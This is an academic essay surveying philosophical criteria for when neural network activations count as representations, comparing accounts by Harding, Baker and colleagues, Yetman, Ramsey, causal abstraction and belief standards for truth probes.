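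The usual objection is that roles alone don't connect a system to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, and that something besides coherence has to pick out the ones that fit our world. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, illustrates the problem. GPT-3 received grids of 0s containing a single 1 and had to name the 1's direction. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, it could also identify south and west, and it could adapt to rotated grids, where the usual directions no longer applied.

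Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that GPT-3 has a stable conceptual space for directions. But rotating all four directions together leaves the relations between them unchanged, so those relations can't determine which one is north, and the examples in the prompt had to do that instead.

Harding mentions two ways a theory can connect a system's states to the outside world. A "two-factor" theory adds a separate account of reference, such as a causal one, and a "long-armed" theory lets a state's role extend to things outside the system. According to Harding, Ned Block argues that long-armed theories collapse into two-factor ones. Either way, the theory needs an account of which outside things matter, and causal theories had trouble providing one.

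Structural-correspondence theories treat representations more like maps. The relations between points on a map of France match the relations between places in France, and relations between activation vectors could likewise match relations in the world. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found that language models' vectors for colour words partly preserve the similarities between the colours.

Correspondence alone isn't enough, because correspondences are too easy to find. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour. Those differences might match some relation in the person's surroundings, but the brain doesn't use the colour of its neurons in any processing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might also match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, which have nothing to do with how the frog catches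 flies. Williams therefore requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence of the required sensitivity. They found that language models name a capital partly by adding a particular vector in certain layers, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts often raised the ranking of the right capital, for example changing "China" to "Beijing", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

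This doesn't show whether the models rely on matching real countries and capitals or on matching how people write about them. Williams suggests separating the two with cases such as Australia, which may appear in text more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could move a model's vectors closer to the political facts or to the pattern in the text, and see which change improves performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pre-trained model and truer answers for a model trained to be truthful.

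Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment. They pushed activations for city names away from the values their probe associated with the correct coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards those values helped only slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues should have measured success by the probability of the answer, because these models had only been trained to predict text. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how much a match with the text would have helped.

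Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models become more alike as they grow because they approximate a single underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. But two models might agree on this without their states being about the same things, or about the structure of reality. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the agreement disappeared when they corrected for larger models being more likely to look similar by chance.

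### Is a text-trained model limited to text?

In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the grounding problem by asking how someone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains each unfamiliar symbol with more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for neural networks, asking how a vector could be about anything other than vectors if the network only relates vectors to each other.

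"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes several things people call grounding, and argues that the only relevant one is referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world. Linking the vector for "football" to vectors for pictures of a football pitch doesn't do this, because it only connects one representation to others. Suppose, as the paper does, that a model were trained to predict recordings of everything that millions of people see, hear and do. Its vectors for words would have rich connections to sights and movements, but the model would still have access only to recordings.

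Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They look instead for a causal and informational link between a state and the world, and a history that gave the state its function. They argue that some language models can have both, particularly after RLHF. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for grounding without RLHF in limited domains, then asks what we gain from grounding that isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that these models understand anything, but grounding would still matter to someone who wants to know what an activation vector is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

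A better argument for worldly content, which doesn't depend on RLHF, is Goldstein and Levinstein's point that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics, and it might form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Williams gives the example of a model imitating someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Its final output has to match the text, but an intermediate vector would be about the world. Training on text therefore doesn't rule out worldly content, but finding out whether a given model works this way would require an experiment like the one with Australia's capital.

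Sceptics often appeal to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages between two islanders. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to connect the word with coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view about what the octopus represents. The octopus's states carry information about what the islanders discuss, but we can't tell from the story whether they also have the right structure, effects or history.

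Other sceptics focus on what models write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only a speaker's intentions can determine whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or sports equipment, and that language models lack such intentions. This argument doesn't directly apply to activations. A model could have different vectors for the two kinds of bat, with different effects on what it predicts next, without intending to communicate anything. But the claim that one of those vectors is about the animal still needs support from a theory of content.

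Harding avoids this dispute by stipulating the task, because researchers need a test for representation whichever side is right. Her examples are also mostly linguistic, and whether a noun is plural is already a property of the text. The drawback of stipulating the task, as the "the keys is" example showed, is that the same vector can be right for one task and wrong for another.

### When no edit separates two properties

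Even after we stipulate the task, two properties can fit the experiments equally well. Suppose that every edit that lowers one probe's confidence that a passage is about Paris also lowers another probe's confidence that it is about France. Such an edit can't be an ablate intervention for Paris, because it fails the control condition for France, and it can't be one for France, because it fails the control condition for Paris. Harding says that in some cases like this it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which property the activations represent.

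Researchers should first rule out simpler explanations. Their inputs may contain too few passages about Lyon, or about Paris, Texas, to separate the two properties. The edit may also be larger than necessary. If the two probes' predictions still change together under the random edits that Harding recommends as a comparison, the activations probably encode the properties in closely related ways, though better methods might still separate them.

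No edit can separate some pairs of properties. In a fixed body of text, "contains the word 'Paris'" and "contains a word with the typical contexts of 'Paris'" apply to the same passages if no other word shares those contexts. Probes for the two properties would train on identical labels, so a probe for one would work equally well for the other. No edit could make every such probe less certain about one property while preserving its predictions about the other. Taken literally, Harding's definitions then provide no ablate intervention for either property, so it makes sense to treat the two as one.

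A function theorist might still distinguish them by asking which one explains how training shaped the vector. But if the two always occurred together during training, it isn't clear how to use the training history to choose between them. The same problem arises for the toad if everything small, dark and moving in its ancestors' ponds was food.

### Is there a fact to find?

On the pragmatic view, content depends partly on what we are trying to explain, so we shouldn't expect a single right answer in these cases. Frances Egan's "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014) defends an influential version of this view. According to Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), Egan holds that attributions of content are theoretical posits, not descriptions of intrinsic properties of mental states. An engineer who wants to correct a model's geographical errors might therefore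 say that the "Paris" vector represents a city, while another who studies how the model processes tokens might say that it represents a word. Harding suggests that her own approach, which starts from tests and leaves the choice of theory open, could count as a form of the "representational pragmatism" she associates with Rosa Cao's 2022 work.

Researchers also make choices about the vehicle. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace (2025) discusses how neuroscientists compress or ignore some of the variation in patterns of neural activity. Mace concludes that this justifies their practice but doesn't support realism about robust vehicles. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they choose a layer or reduce thousands of numbers to one direction.

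The main objection to the pragmatic view is that content seems to explain a network's success, and a label that researchers choose for their own convenience can't make a network succeed. A pragmatist can reply that experiments limit the choice to labels that predict how edits to a vector change the output. The label "bananas" wouldn't predict this for the "Paris" vector. Wu's objection is harder to answer. Even if we assign the content, we still need to explain why a system is eligible for such an interpretation when a rock isn't. Pointing to information and use is a start, but it brings back the question that the other theories tried to answer.

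An error theory goes further and holds that all claims about what networks represent are false. Swampman, indeterminate content and grounding pose no problem for it, because it doesn't attribute any content. Its difficulty is explaining why such claims are so successful. For example, someone who believed that Othello-GPT's activations represented the board could have predicted how editing a square would change the model's moves.

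An error theorist can reply that the network's arithmetic fully determines the result, and that "represents" is a useful fiction, like talk of the sun rising. But the researchers wouldn't have known from the arithmetic alone which numbers to change to turn a black disc white. If descriptions in terms of the board pick out real patterns in how the network works, it is unclear what the error theorist gains by calling them false.

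Error theory is more plausible for some kinds of content than for others. Someone could accept that activations represent that a noun is plural but deny that anything in a text-trained model is about the city of Paris. A noun's number is a property of the input text, so the first claim doesn't need a theory connecting the model to anything beyond its text.

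## Which other criteria have been proposed, and where do their verdicts differ?

Even for content as modest as a noun's number, researchers disagree about what a state has to do to represent it. Three simple cases bring out the differences:

- An idle coordinate: one coordinate of an activation vector is 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but later layers ignore it and get the subject's number from elsewhere.
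- An exclusive-or code: the subject is plural exactly when two coordinates, each 0 or 1, differ. The next layer computes the exclusive-or and uses the result to choose the verb.
- A thermostat: a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating.

Harding's conditions exclude the idle coordinate, because ablating it wouldn't affect the verb. They can admit the exclusive-or code, but only if the researcher sets aside Harding's preference for linear proxy probes, since no linear probe can read the code. If all the proxies were linear, none would succeed, and any edit would trivially meet her requirement that every successful proxy become less certain.

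Harding wrote her conditions for neural networks, but they don't rule out a thermostat. The shape of its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, and the heating depends on that shape. The strip can also misrepresent the temperature, since a candle beneath it would straighten it as if the room were warm. Bending it back to the shape that matches the room's actual temperature would turn the heating on again.

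### Information, usable information and use

Baker and colleagues sort ideas about representation into three levels. At the level of information, all three cases count as representations, because the coordinates depend statistically on number and the strip depends statistically on temperature.

At the level of usable information, a state has to be potentially useful to the system, which means that its information should bear on the system's goals and be in a format that a later stage could read. A state can have one of these features without the other. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode but irrelevant. The output of the retina carries relevant information about which objects are in view, but a simple decoder can't extract it without further processing. Baker and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether a state needs both features,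 since they first require both and then write "and/or".

The idle coordinate meets both criteria, because grammatical number matters for choosing verbs and a linear probe can read it. For the exclusive-or code, the answer depends on whose decoder we consider. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's own brain can decode objects from the retina's output, so the retina might represent objects for that person but not for an outsider with a simple decoder. Similarly, the network can use the code because its next layer reads it, but a researcher with a linear probe can't.

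At the level of use, a state has to affect what the system does. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many states in their visual system may carry information about the directions of individual dots, but only those that affect the judgement count at this level.

Baker and colleagues think the levels serve different research, so they deny that the later ones are more correct. Information is enough for an engineer studying how much of the input a layer keeps. Usable information supports explanations of how a system could do a task. It is also the relevant level for someone who plans to fine-tune a model for a new purpose, since further training could lead the model to use the idle coordinate. Explaining how the system actually does the task requires evidence of use.

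A researcher who studies only use can also miss information that isn't being used yet. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet use it to understand anybody, but the memory may help them once they start learning the language.

At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster. Some said they thought about representation at a more demanding level than the one they used in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse. This suggests one way misunderstandings arise. A paper may show only that grammatical number is usable, while its author and readers take "the model represents number" to explain how it chooses verbs.

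### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman says that a system S's internal state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

The information condition requires only that the mutual information be above zero, so it is easier to meet than Harding's requirement that a probe succeed. Exploitability means that S's behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits the content. For example, someone who could use a map only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit its information about streets.

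Behaviour is robust if small changes in conditions don't disrupt it. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. A purely physical explanation of its success would change with the conditions, whereas a representation of the feeder's location helps explain its success in all of them.

The role condition requires R to be part of the causal mechanism behind the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but a driver does nothing that depends on the ink. Yetman concludes that the map doesn't represent the ink. Strictly, this doesn't follow, because he presents his conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation. To exclude the ink, or the idle coordinate, he has to treat role as necessary.

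Yetman considers his account mostly complementary to Harding's. He finds the two accounts' information conditions nearly identical and her condition on use closely related to his conditions on behaviour and role. Unlike Harding, he leaves out misrepresentation, allows any feature as content, including objects and propositions, and does not tie representation to a particular task.

Yetman accepts, however, that whether behaviour is robust depends partly on the task and the environment, so his verdicts depend partly on them too. He discusses a finding by McCoy and colleagues (2019) that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The rule works on common test sets but fails on sets designed to expose it.

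Harding's and Yetman's accounts can also disagree when two parts of a network can each supply the same information, such as the subject's number. Ablating one part leaves the output unchanged, so by Harding's definition the network doesn't use the information in that part. On Yetman's account, each part can still play a causal role. Yetman gives the example of lightning striking a house during a grease fire, where either would have burned the house down, and says that both played a causal role.

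The thermostat seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions. The strip's response to temperature looks robust, since it keeps the room warm whether the wind is blowing or someone has left a door open. Yet Yetman's introduction appears to exclude the thermostat, because it contrasts representations with reflexes and with feedback loops that continuously control some variable, and a thermostat is a feedback loop.

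### Ramsey and the mere relay

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it functions as one inside the system. He calls this the job description challenge. A state doesn't meet it just by responding to one thing and causing another. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

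A map does meet the challenge. A driver can use it to plan a route, and the route will be right because the lines on the map are arranged like the streets. If we described the map only as a piece of paper that causes the driver to turn, we couldn't explain why the turns lead to the right place.

By this standard, the thermostat's strip is a relay. We can explain everything it does by saying that it bends in the cold and closes a switch, and saying that it represents the temperature seems to add nothing. The exclusive-or code might fail as well, even though the network uses it, because a state that responds to plural subjects and causes plural verbs also looks like a relay. Othello-GPT's board is a better candidate. A move is legal only if several squares stand in the right relation, and the network's choice of moves changes appropriately when researchers edit one of those squares.

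One possible defence of the thermostat appeals to function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature. The paper then asks whether the thermometer is a representation in itself or only for someone. The thermostat works without anyone reading it, so its strip doesn't need to represent anything for a person. But its function is to switch the heating on and off, which a relay can also do.

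Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes representation more readily. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This description predicts what the thermostat will do, but Ramsey's challenge is to say what it explains that a wiring diagram doesn't.

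### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out a theory of the same name for testing whether a simpler algorithm describes how a network computes its answers. For the circuit discussed earlier, that algorithm has one variable for whether two shapes match and another for whether two faces match, and it answers yes when both variables have the same value.

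To test whether a trained network works this way, the researcher matches each variable to some of the network's activations and then performs interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose both pairs match in one input, so both variables are 1 and the answer is yes. In a second input, the shapes differ, so the shape variable is 0. Copying this 0 into the algorithm's first run changes its answer to no. If the researcher has found the right activations for the shape variable, copying them from the network's second run into its first should also change the network's answer to no.

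Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that researchers studying large language models can be seen as aiming for an approximate match, and this share measures how close the match is.

The idle coordinate fails this test if the algorithm uses number to choose the verb, because swapping the coordinate never changes the network's choice. The exclusive-or code passes if the researcher copies both coordinates, since the subject's number comes with them. Copying just one would often give the wrong verb. The thermostat passes easily, because copying the strip's shape from a cold room into a warm one turns on the heating, which matches an algorithm that heats the room whenever the temperature reads low. Since even a relay can match a simple algorithm,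 passing the test doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge.

Causal abstraction allows for error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label. On the paper's account, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents the inputs, and that this perhaps helps explain the wrong label.

### When the mapping can be anything

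Networks often don't keep an algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. Researchers therefore use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activation vector in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and then convert the result back:

h → φ(h) → swap some coordinates → φ⁻¹ → h′

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it solves if φ can be any reversible function. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that each input gets its own vector at every layer, and that some vector at each layer would produce each possible output. The network must also be large enough to align with the algorithm's sequence of steps.

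Roughly, the result holds because φ can store the whole input in the coordinates that aren't being swapped. A swap then creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match with the algorithm therefore comes from φ rather than from the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". The algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABBA or ABAB and uses that to pick the answer. With a flexible neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, before any training. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters couldn't do the task either, but the algorithm still aligned with them, though less well than before training.

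These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In a version of the matching task with lists of numbers instead of pictures, one algorithm first copied the first item. Its interchange accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

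Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness has the same problem. It requires an explanation to match a model's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. If we use a flexible map to match the explanation's intermediate steps to the activations, wrong steps can match too.

The theorem no longer applies if φ is restricted to linear maps. Researchers usually choose a rotation or reflection, which gives the vector new axes but can't assign an arbitrary code to each input. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

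But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. In the matching task, the accuracy of linear maps dropped substantially at the third layer, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. The third layer might encode the variables non-linearly, or the non-linear map might be computing them itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and compare this problem to the unresolved dispute about probes.

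A less restrictive answer would be to choose the map's complexity in advance, at a level where it does badly on randomised copies of the network, and count only the trained network's advantage over those copies. The results for the 410-million-parameter model suggest that this could work, since non-linear maps with only one or two layers matched it perfectly late in training but not at the start. This would allow some non-linear codes without letting the map perform the whole computation itself. It wouldn't show that the later layers read the variables as the map does.

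### Standards for belief

Researchers often train truth probes to find out what a model believes. Calling something a belief is a stronger claim than calling it a representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for it. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what we decode is mostly true on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer.
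- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together logically and don't change when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on these states as beliefs when it produces its output.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test statements. Researchers have to use settled facts, so a probe might detect "true and easy to check online" instead. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's, which were trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

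We can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should be confident that it is one or the other. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to a statement, it should assign about 0.1 to its negation. Coherence is also too weak by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can satisfy coherence roughly as well as truth.

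A model might mark true statements with one direction for geography and the opposite direction for chemistry. This would violate uniformity even if the model could use both directions successfully, because reading truth from the activations would require a different decoder for each subject.

A truth probe with a high score on labelled statements has therefore met only one of the four requirements. Researchers should also try it on negations, combinations of statements, paraphrases and unfamiliar subjects, and test whether the model uses what the probe detects. The experiments on Gemma's truth probe showed that parts of the same probe can differ a lot on that last test.

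A label for truth that the model didn't use would fail the use criterion. A thermostat would fail the coherence criterion because it can't combine "it is cold" with other claims. If a model encoded truth as an exclusive-or and relied on it, the verdict would depend partly on how easily we could measure or interpret that encoding. Herrmann and Levinstein want belief-like states to be useful to interpreters, so they exclude states that play the role of belief but that we can't easily measure or interpret. This is a sensible limit on what researchers should report, but it has the odd implication that a model could gain beliefs because someone built a better decoder.

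The accuracy requirement is also awkward because a model deliberately trained on falsehoods could fail it despite having consistent beliefs and acting on them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it could be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training. For models trained on ordinary text, they prefer truth as the standard because it is easier to check and better explains success.

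Yetman says that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be reasonable requirements for beliefs, which are one kind of representation, but not for representations in general.

### Concepts and propositions

A belief is about how things are, so its content must be a proposition and not just a concept. Chalmers illustrates the difference with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". The concepts of killing and of humans could be active in both cases, so detecting them wouldn't tell us which of the two a system represents.

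The hypothesis about the doctor and the patient has the same structure. Finding the concepts "doctor", "patient", "male" and "female" in GPT-3's activations wouldn't tell us which person the model treats as male. We have to test for the doctor's gender, not just the presence of the concept "male".

Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model's output mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified the model as the bridge. Yetman thinks features like this one appear to meet all four of his conditions. But the experiment doesn't show that the model represents any particular proposition about the bridge, such as that the bridge is large.

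Chalmers points out that a system could represent the same proposition as something it believes, wants or merely supposes, so even finding the proposition wouldn't reveal the system's attitude to it. For example, a model reading "Suppose that the earth is flat" may need to represent that the earth is flat to work out what would follow. A probe that detected this proposition wouldn't show that the model believed it. To tell a belief from a goal, we would have to edit the state and see whether that changes what the model predicts or what it tries to bring about.

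### Are Harding's conditions too weak or too strong?

The table shows how each account applies to the three cases. For the standards for belief, the coordinates record whether a statement is true rather than whether a subject is plural.

| Account | Idle coordinate | Exclusive-or code | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | No | Yes, with a non-linear proxy | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues: information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
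| Baker and colleagues: usable | Yes | Depends on the decoder | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues: used | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yetman | No, if role is necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Ramsey | No | Doubtful | No |
| Causal abstraction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Herrmann and Levinstein (belief) | No | Only if we can measure it | No |

The best argument that Harding's conditions are too weak is that simple relays can meet them. A firing pin carries information about the trigger, the gun depends on the pin to fire, and a hard knock can move the pin when nobody has pulled the trigger. If a firing pin meets the conditions, showing that a language model's activations meet them seems to establish much less than "represents" usually implies. The researcher also chooses both the task and the property, which makes it easier to find something that meets the conditions.

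In Harding's defence, whether content does explanatory work depends partly on how complicated the system is. We can follow every step in a thermostat, so we lose nothing by leaving out representation. With Othello-GPT, treating the activations as representing a board lets us predict the effects of edits. Harding's tests also require more than a causal chain, because the edit must change one property, leave others alone and affect the output in the expected way.

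Her account is arguably too strong because of the states it leaves out. It excludes information that the network doesn't use but that could matter after more training. It can also miss a state that has a backup, or a code that her preferred linear proxies can't decode. If no edit can change one property without changing another, her test for use can't show that the network uses either.

The complaint about idle information is the least serious, since such information can't explain how a network succeeds at its current task, and we can still call it usable. The other complaints arise mainly because Harding says a network uses information if and only if an intervention has a particular result. That result is better treated as evidence of use, since a network might use information even if the available probes and edits can't show it.

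Her three informal conditions are loose enough to admit a thermostat, and her formal tests are so strict that they can miss information a network uses. These problems need separate fixes, because relaxing the tests wouldn't exclude the thermostat and adding Ramsey's demand wouldn't help find a backup.
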